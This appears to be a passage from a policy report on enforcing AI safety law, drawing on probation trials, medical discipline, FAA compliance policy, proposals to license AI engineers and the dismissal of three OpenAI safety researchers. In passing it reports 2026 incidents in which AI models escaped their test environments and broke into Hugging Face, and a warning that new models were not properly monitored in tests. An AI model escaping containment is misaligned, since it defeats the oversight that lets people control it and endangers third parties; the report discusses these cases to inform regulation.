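Ten day-care centres are a small sample, and collecting a child late is not much like releasing an unsafe AI system. Still, the warning applies well to AI laws whose maximum fines are small and known in advance. New York's law, for example, caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is little to a developer with billions in revenue. Companies are less likely to treat the EU's fines as a price, because the Commission can also take a model off the market. Parents could also be sure that the teacher would notice they were late, whereas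 a company may expect to avoid a fine entirely. Careless violations are harder to explain as a choice to pay the fine. Cases of hallucinated citations kept rising through 2025 while judges were imposing fines, but few of those lawyers had decided that citing a fake case was worth the money.

### Swift, mild penalties for people on probation

Hawaii's HOPE programme uses small but almost certain penalties for people on probation. A judge warns them that every violation will have a consequence, and they phone a hotline each day to learn whether they have to take a drug test. A failed test means a few days in jail, starting almost at once, and the stays get longer with each violation.

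In the first randomised trial of HOPE, published in 2009, rearrests and probation revocations fell by more than 50% over 12 months, according to Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews trials of social programmes. By January 2015, 28 American states were using HOPE or a similar programme.

The US government then paid for a larger trial in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Researchers randomly assigned 743 people to HOPE and 761 to ordinary probation. Based on the trial, CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations, rates the programme "ineffective". There was no significant difference in arrests between the groups. People in HOPE were less likely to fail a drug test at the 12-month follow-up, though only 149 people took one, and they had more recorded probation violations. CrimeSolutions gives conflicting results for new convictions, reporting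 no difference in one passage and more convictions in the HOPE group in another.

Poor delivery explains only part of this. Each site met a basic standard on at least nine of the programme's 11 main elements, although not all of them held hearings quickly. Arrests fell in Arkansas and Texas, but *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie, Zajac and colleagues, 2016) concluded that HOPE was unlikely to bring better outcomes and lower costs for broad groups of moderate- and high-risk people. Even the Marron Institute's *Experimental findings on HOPE probation*, which describes the Hawaii programme as an impressive success, calls the new findings "not especially favorable".

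The people in the second trial had been arrested about seven times on average, and many had a history of drug offences. A company with lawyers and a compliance department should find it easier than they did to respond to incentives. But the penalties in HOPE came within days, while Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI more than 20 months after first blocking ChatGPT. Nobody has tested swift, certain penalties on AI companies because no regulator can yet deliver them.

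Frequent drug tests give officials more chances to find a violation, so the higher count in the HOPE group may partly reflect closer supervision. Reported AI safety incidents will probably also rise for the same reason when more developers have to report them, so an increase over the first few years would not show that the new laws had failed.

### Doctors who face discipline again

Studies of doctors come closest to testing the schemes in this report, because they follow professionals after a disciplinary sanction. Grant and Alfred published one of the best-known in 2007. According to California Healthline's *Doctors and Nurses*, they found that American state boards imposed very different sanctions for similar violations, and they recommended rehabilitation for doctors who could improve and revocation for those who kept offending. The review of earlier research in *Why Quantifying Recidivism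 After Remediation Is So Difficult* (2022) gives the repeat rates, which were 9.7% for doctors who had received a mild sanction and more than 20% for those who had received a medium or severe one.

Later research covers other places. *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022) followed doctors and physician assistants in Washington State. HCPLive's *Canadian Study Finds Small Number of Docs Responsible for Most Disciplinary Actions* reports on ten years of discipline in Canada. Research in California covers clinicians, mostly doctors and pharmacists, who had passed remedial courses in ethics or professional conduct.

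| Group | Period | Offended or disciplined again |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian doctors | 2000–2009 | 51 of 606 (8.4%) |
| Washington State doctors and physician assistants | 2008–2020 | 66 of 975 (6.8%) |
| California clinicians after a remedial course | 6 to 11 years after the course | 20 of 210 (9.5%), only 6 of them for the same misconduct |

Most disciplined clinicians, then, do not face discipline from their regulator again, but this is weak evidence that the sanctions worked. None of these studies has a comparison group of equally risky doctors who were not disciplined, and some of the clinicians will have retired or moved to another state. The California figures come from the company that runs the courses, and they leave out anyone who failed, as well as 87 clinicians whose original misconduct was not on record. In Washington, an average of more than seven years passed between a complaint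 and a repeat offender's first disciplinary action, so new misconduct could easily stay off the record until after a study ended.

Doctors who receive severe sanctions reoffend more often, but this doesn't show that severe sanctions cause more repeat harm. Boards give them to the doctors they consider most dangerous, who would probably have reoffended more often anyway.

Canadian data support counting earlier discipline as an aggravating factor. Regulators there disciplined at most 0.11% of doctors in a year, or about 1% over the decade. The rate among doctors already disciplined was about eight times as high. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* recommends that boards consider revocation when a doctor repeatedly commits lesser wrongs, especially after retraining. It adds that inappropriate comments or touching nearly always come before a sexual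 violation. Boards can act on such a pattern only if they keep records of minor complaints, including those that led to no action.

In Washington, almost half of the repeat discipline was for failing to comply with an earlier order. A doctor who misses a required course is not necessarily harming patients. More than half of the repeat offenders worked alone, compared with 7% of the state's clinicians, which suggests that isolation contributes to repeat offenses, as well as character. Since 2017 the state has assigned each disciplined clinician a compliance officer who explains the order and checks in regularly. AI regulators could copy this inexpensive measure for small deployers that must meet conditions after a breach.

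The Washington study also raises the possibility of bias. Doctors who trained abroad made up 29% of the repeat offenders, and 75% of the neglect complaints against them came from communication problems. The researchers suggest that discrimination could affect everything from the first complaint to the final penalty, though they did not test for it. Bias could also affect how tribunals judge remorse, since doctors' language and culture influence how remorseful they seem.

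### Does retraining work?

The best evidence of improvement concerns retraining. *Competence Assessment and Structured Educational Remediation* (2022) compared 34 doctors whose patient records were being monitored by outside reviewers. Medical boards had sent nearly all of them. Thirteen had first completed an assessment and a personal education plan lasting six to 18 months, in which an experienced colleague regularly went through their cases with them. The other 21 went straight to monitoring. Reviewers, who did not know which doctors had taken the training, rated 3% of the trained group's records as below standard, compared with 14% of the untrained group's.

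That difference is large, but the organisation that ran the training also ran the study, the doctors were not randomly assigned, and the trained group included only doctors who finished successfully. Two older Canadian studies differ on how often retraining works. In Ontario, all 81 doctors in one group were practising as well as their peers about six years after an assessment and simple educational help. In Quebec, only 30% to 40% of poorly performing doctors improved after a remedial programme.

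AI regulators could use this method. An outside laboratory could run a corrected chatbot and several uncorrected ones through the same difficult conversations, and have reviewers score the answers without knowing which system produced them. Because a developer can give the laboratory thousands of conversations in a day, the result would be more reliable than a comparison of 34 doctors, but it would still show only how the system performs in a test.

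### Correction instead of punishment in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees American airlines, pilots and airports, deliberately moved down the pyramid when it changed its enforcement policy in 2015. When someone breaks a safety rule by accident and is willing and able to comply, inspectors now normally respond with counselling, training or a change of procedure. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains that the FAA keeps penalties for reckless, intentional or criminal behaviour and for significant safety risks. Inspectors must refer a case for possible legal action when a company fails to complete its correction.

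The policy changed what inspectors do. AIN's *GAO Seeks Better Oversight of FAA's Compliance Approach* (2020) reports that administrative actions, such as warning letters, had dropped from 6,000 a year in 2012 to 2,000, while legal actions had declined slightly. These figures don't show whether flying became safer, because the FAA had told its staff to take fewer such actions.

Aviation Week's *FAA To Enhance Compliance Program Management, Analysis* mentions common airport safety problems that, according to officials, did not recur after correction. But GAO found that only three of the FAA's eight safety offices had begun to evaluate the policy after almost five years. It also cited an official finding that the FAA had let one airline fly for nearly two years with many aircraft that did not comply with weight and balance rules.

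The FAA has since assessed the policy every year, as GAO confirmed in May 2025. These assessments are a weak check on whether the policy works, because each office supplies its own figures and the FAA reports the results internally. Serious airline accidents are also too rare to show the effect of one policy change, however good the evaluation.

The FAA's approach suits AI only where a regulator can check that a correction has worked. The FAA has inspectors, decades of data on minor incidents, and the power to suspend a company's or pilot's certificate if the problem returns. An agency without these would have to rely on the company's own report that it had fixed the problem.

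### What is known about companies

Research on corporate offending is more directly relevant to AI developers, though it is scarcer. In a 2016 review, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies of corporate crime. They found that single measures, such as fines or inspections, had inconsistent effects, and that regulators who used several measures together did better. Braithwaite lists the review in *Responsive regulation* as support for his approach.

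That supports giving a regulator many tools, which few AI regulators have. It does not show that the regulator should use the mildest one first, since a combination of inspections, advice and heavy fines could also work if the regulator started with one of the harsher ones.

### When there is no second chance

Escalating sanctions takes time and requires the regulator to have another opportunity to act. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid model as always starting enforcement at the bottom. Baldwin and Black (2008) object in *Really responsive regulation* that this may not be feasible for potentially catastrophic risks, where a regulator may have to go straight to the higher levels.

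The Hyatt walkways killed 114 people the first time they failed. Missouri's board revoked the engineers' licences afterwards, which protected the users of later buildings but could not help the people in the lobby.

Some AI systems could do harm on a much larger scale than a careless doctor, who injures one patient at a time. A fault in a popular model can affect millions of people before a regulator sends its first warning letter, so what the law treats as a first offence may already be a mass accident.

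Fines cannot deter developers enough when the damage far exceeds what they can pay. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion neglects its safety duties, and criminals use its model to shut down hospitals and power grids, causing €100 billion in damage. Under the EU's usual limit of 3% of turnover, the largest fine would be €300 million, or 0.3% of the damage. Even if the regulator were certain to catch the developer, a company that counted only its own costs would take far too much risk. Raising the limit would help only up to the amount the company could pay.

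Defenders of graduated sanctions can reply that regulators don't have to start with the mildest penalty. Britain's medical tribunals already expect at least a 12-month suspension for the highest-risk sexual misconduct, and the Texas engineering board suggests revocation for gross negligence even on a first offence. The FAA does not offer its gentler treatment to reckless people. An AI regulator could start by ordering a model's withdrawal when a developer has skipped a test for a catastrophic risk, and keep warnings for missing paperwork.

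A regulator can also restrict operations before anyone is hurt. California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways after repeated incidents that had injured nobody, and the European Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings. This answers much of the objection, but an order based on a prediction will sometimes stop a safe product, which hurts the company and its users.

Regulators can also act on near misses, before a catastrophe happens. GAO explains that American aviation has so few accidents that its regulator has to look for hazards in less serious incidents. AI developers had several such incidents in 2026, including some in which models escaped their test environments. Neither the July escape nor the September one caused a catastrophe, but a regulator that treated the first as a warning could have responded more severely to the second.

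Graduated sanctions depend on someone recognising the danger in time. OpenAI learned that its safety case was wrong only when its research model reached the live internet. Some harms may also come without any smaller incident first. For those, a regulator has to decide from tests and safety cases whether a system should run at all. The developer's inexperience or willingness to apologise should not affect that decision, though it can still affect the size of a fine afterwards.

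## Should AI developers be licensed and disciplined as professionals?

When an AI system causes harm, the company pays the fine, and the people who built or approved the system can do the same job for a rival. Missouri's engineering board could stop the designers of the Hyatt Regency walkways from doing that, because it controlled their licences. Most AI engineers have no licence, since many American states exempt people who work on their employer's own products from needing one.

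The argument over licensing software engineers is decades old, as Schneier (2024) points out in *Licensing AI Engineers*. Texas began licensing them in 1998, and a national exam followed in 2013. Only 81 people sat its first five rounds, and the organisers dropped it in 2019. Engineers have little reason to earn a licence that no employer asks for, so a voluntary scheme for AI would probably fail too.

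### Sharma's proposal

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes that nobody should build commercial AI products without a licence. A witness mentioned the paper at a Senate subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham.

Engineers would first take a degree that covered safety, security and ethics, which few AI degrees now require, and then prove their competence to a licensing board. Sharma wants a single federal board, with half its members from outside AI engineering. The board would decide what counts as AI engineering, for example whether it includes collecting training data or testing a finished model. It might also create grades of licence, much as nurse practitioners can now do some of a doctor's work.

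The board and professional associations would write detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for these standards is the manual American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years to produce. People harmed by an engineer's substandard work could sue for malpractice, even if they had never dealt with the engineer, and no contract could remove that right. Sharma expects employers to pay for the insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give managers a reason not to push engineers into risky work.

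Discipline would follow the pattern of American medical boards. A colleague or a member of the public would complain to the board, which would investigate and send serious cases to a hearing, with a right of appeal. The board could impose the usual sanctions, from censure to revocation. If an engineer built a tool for screening job applicants and never checked the training data for bias, the board might require a course and monitor her next project. If she knew about the bias and hid it from the buyer, the board could revoke her licence. Sharma lists the penalties without explaining how to choose among them, so the board would need something like the American Bar Association's four questions.

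She would not require a licence for academic research or open-source work, which she compares to medical research by doctors who treat no patients. That exemption looks risky after 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, not while serving customers. Such tests can harm strangers, so a board should treat testing as part of the licensed work, wherever it happens.

### Does malpractice law need a licence?

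Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, would rely more on the courts. In a 2020 article, he argued that courts should treat software developers as professionals when someone sues them. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), he asks whether courts should treat people who train AI models the same way.

Whether AI developers are treated as professionals determines what a jury may decide. Suppose every company that makes medical chatbots tests them for two weeks, and one chatbot gives advice that injures a patient. A longer test would have caught the fault.

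| Standard | What the jury decides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Whether two weeks was reasonable, whatever other companies do | The developer may have to pay |
| Professional malpractice | Whether the developer departed from accepted practice in the field | The developer probably wins |
| Strict liability | Whether the chatbot caused the injury | The developer pays |

In a malpractice case, experts testify about what practitioners customarily do, and the jury cannot conclude that the whole field is careless. Choi would reserve this deference to custom for work that meets three conditions: practitioners must rely on judgement because the science is uncertain, some bad outcomes are unavoidable even with competent work, and society needs the service anyway. Medicine meets all three. Some patients die however good their care, and a jury without medical training could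 easily blame the doctor.

Choi considers software developers professionals but calls AI work "a closer question". People who train models choose some settings by trial and error, which favours treating them as professionals. But much of their other work is routine, and test scores give a court more objective evidence of care than it usually has for ordinary software. Choi also doubts that AI services are essential yet. For the time being he prefers strict liability, which American law once applied to air travel for similar reasons. There is less reason to doubt that AI is essential now that lawyers, doctors and taxi passengers use it every day, though a service can be common without being essential.

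Sharma believes that courts will not defer to AI engineers' customs until the engineers have a formal licence. Choi replies that a licence isn't necessary, because judges applied malpractice law to doctors and lawyers when both professions had poor training and weak rules. Choi has the stronger historical argument, but American courts have mostly refused to recognise malpractice by programmers, and a licence might change their minds. His view may also carry some weight with judges, since his *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as an adviser to the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

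Treating AI developers as professionals could reduce their liability. In her Jotwell review of Choi's article, Rebecca Crootof points out that professional status would give legal force to the AI community's ethical principles, but that ordinary negligence might expose developers to much more liability. Professional status would protect developers who follow the field's usual practice, even if the whole field tests too little. Sharma presents this protection to engineers as one benefit of joining the profession. It would be safer to agree on standards first and keep ordinary negligence or strict liability until then.

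### Licensing the company instead

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models or use AI for risky purposes such as facial recognition. Neither idea became law. California's permits for driverless cars show how such a licence might work. The state could bar Waymo from freeways without working out which engineer was at fault.

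Sharma objects that licensing companies or models would concentrate talented engineers at the biggest firms. A personal licence would let them leave, start a company and reassure investors with their credentials. That would help founders of small firms that build on other companies' models, but it would do little for anyone who wants to build the most advanced models because, as Choi notes, only a handful of organisations have had enough computing power.

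A regulator can use a company's licence to stop a dangerous product, and a person's licence to keep a reckless engineer from taking the same habits to another firm. British healthcare uses both, with hospitals registering with the Care Quality Commission and doctors with the General Medical Council.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The strongest argument for a personal licence is that it imposes a duty that outranks the employer's orders. In Sharma's example, a hospital wants a doctor to see twice as many patients a day. The doctor can refuse if patients would suffer, because obeying would be malpractice. An AI engineer whose manager wants to skip a safety test can currently only object, resign or risk dismissal.

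In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for "a breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, but gave no details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation.

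The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, gave a separate account for each of them:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to the letter, he made every effort to follow the company's policies as they then stood. In a separate post on X, reported by ABC News, he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.
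- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do, then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

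The main conflict is over the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say that staff were still writing them during an unprecedented investigation. An outsider cannot settle this without seeing the policies and the messages. On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them.

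A professional duty could have changed the dispute, because it would probably have included a written rule. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, for example, requires engineers whose judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority. An AI code could specify which evaluators staff may speak to and what information they must withhold. The three researchers asked OpenAI for something similar, a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

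A profession would also have a tribunal independent of the employer. If OpenAI believed that Korbak had leaked secrets, it could have complained to the licensing board, which would have heard both sides and given reasons for its decision. The researchers might still have lost. Doctors and lawyers have to keep records of their work, and a tribunal could well have criticised the use of disappearing messages even if it found no leak.

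A licence would not guarantee the jobs of AI engineers who object to harmful work. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor employed by a drug company objected to developing a children's medicine that contained a lot of saccharin, and left after the company took her off the project. New Jersey's highest court held that employees could sue if dismissed for refusing to violate a clear public policy, and that a professional code might express such a policy. But it ruled against her because the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research. An oath to "do no harm" would help AI engineers in court only if somebody had turned it into specific rules.

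California's SB 53 already protects some safety staff at large AI developers from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. Adding approved outside evaluators to the list would be much quicker than creating a profession, and would help the next person in Korbak's position more.

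### Standards, capture and work abroad

Sharma's critics can reasonably ask how a board would discipline engineers for breaking standards that don't exist. She answers that medicine is partly an art too, and that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. A profession can prohibit the worst practices before it agrees on the best ones. This argument is persuasive for basic errors, such as selling hospitals a diagnostic tool that nobody has properly tested, but less so for the most advanced models, where experts disagree about which tests would reveal a danger.

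Existing companies and engineers could also capture the board and use it to keep out competitors. Sharma concedes that doctors have done this, and that some licensing requirements make little sense. American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She accepts that medical boards lack the money and staff to enforce their standards. She would fund the AI board properly, appoint lay members and let a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), enforce the standards.

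She also relies on antitrust law, because in 2015 the Supreme Court let the FTC act against a North Carolina dental board that had driven out cheaper teeth-whitening businesses. That ruling concerned a state board, and it may not help against the federal board she proposes, because federal agencies are generally immune from antitrust suits.

Choi asks whether the public should trust an occupation to govern itself when many of its most prominent members believe that it can't. Leading AI researchers have warned that their field could endanger humanity, and some have called for outside control. A board with a minority of engineers would partly address this concern, although it would be closer to ordinary regulation than to a self-governing profession.

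Companies might also move the work to a country that requires no licence. Texas addresses this problem for bridges by requiring a licensed engineer's seal wherever someone drew the plans. A law could similarly require a licensed person to approve any AI system sold in the United States. But such a law could not stop a foreign developer from publishing a model for anyone to download.

### Large teams and junior staff

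Hundreds of people may work on one model, and no single engineer understands all of it. AI agents may also do some of the work, as when Anthropic had an agent run the first search for the company's own incidents. Sharma would make the person who gives final approval responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests, much as an engineer's seal makes the engineer responsible for a design.

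Licensing the person who approves a release works only if that person can stop it. Otherwise, a company could give the title to someone junior, who would sign under pressure and lose the licence when things went wrong. Texas addresses this risk by requiring engineers in responsible charge to have real authority over the work. An AI law could give the approver the power to delay a release, and could punish a company that overruled them without recording why.

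In medicine, blame can fall heavily on a junior. In 2011 a six-year-old boy died of sepsis in a Leicester hospital after a trainee, Hadiza Bawa-Garba, failed to recognise how ill he was. She was covering for absent colleagues, the computer system had failed, and the consultant was away for much of the day. A jury convicted her of manslaughter. The medical tribunal took the hospital's failings into account and suspended her for a year, but the regulator persuaded the High Court to strike her off the medical register. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension in 2018, after thousands of doctors had protested.

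A disciplinary board can avoid this by considering working conditions, as the tribunal did, but it can discipline only the people it licenses. If AI engineers were licensed and their executives were not, the board could punish the engineer who signed but not the manager who set the deadline.

### Making senior managers answerable

Since 2016, senior managers at British banks have needed a regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. The scheme has covered most other financial firms since 2019. If a firm breaks the rules, the regulator can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but it must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before it took effect. Firms must also ask for references covering an applicant's past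 six years, so a manager's next employer can learn about past misconduct.

Regulators have punished few people under the scheme, and these are among the best-known cases:

| Manager | Conduct | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays (2018) | Tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower | £642,430 fine |
| Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB (2023) | Did not make sure that a supplier was ready for a move to new computer systems, which locked many customers out of their accounts | £81,620 fine |
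| Jes Staley again (2023) | Approved a misleading letter to the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein | Ban from senior roles and a £1.8 million fine, which a tribunal cut to £1.1 million in 2025 |

Abarca's case is the most relevant to AI, because he was careless about technology, not dishonest. His fine came five years after the failure, and TSB itself paid almost 600 times as much, £48.65 million. Staley's cases are better evidence that the scheme can protect whistleblowers and punish a lack of candour.

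The small number of cases might mean that managers became more careful, or that a manager with a good paper trail is hard to punish. Most senior managers surveyed by a regulator in 2020 said the scheme had improved behaviour, but they had an obvious reason to tell their regulator that.

The scheme would still suit AI developers better than a licence for every engineer, at least for now. It would require no exam, no definition of AI engineering and no agreement about the best way to train a model. A regulator would only need to know who was responsible for testing, security, release and incident reporting at perhaps a few dozen companies.

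It would also give internal warnings more force. Constantin reports that the House Democrats' October letter cited a New York Times account of two OpenAI employees who, months before the Hugging Face break-in, warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly answered that quick testing was necessary to keep the releases on schedule. If that account is right, a named head of testing would have had to show what they did after the warning, and the employees who wrote it would have had evidence in their favour.

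Executives might respond by discouraging staff from putting concerns in writing, so the law would need to require records of safety objections. A fine of Abarca's size would also mean little to someone with millions in company shares. The power to bar a person from running an AI company would matter much more, if the regulator was willing to use it.
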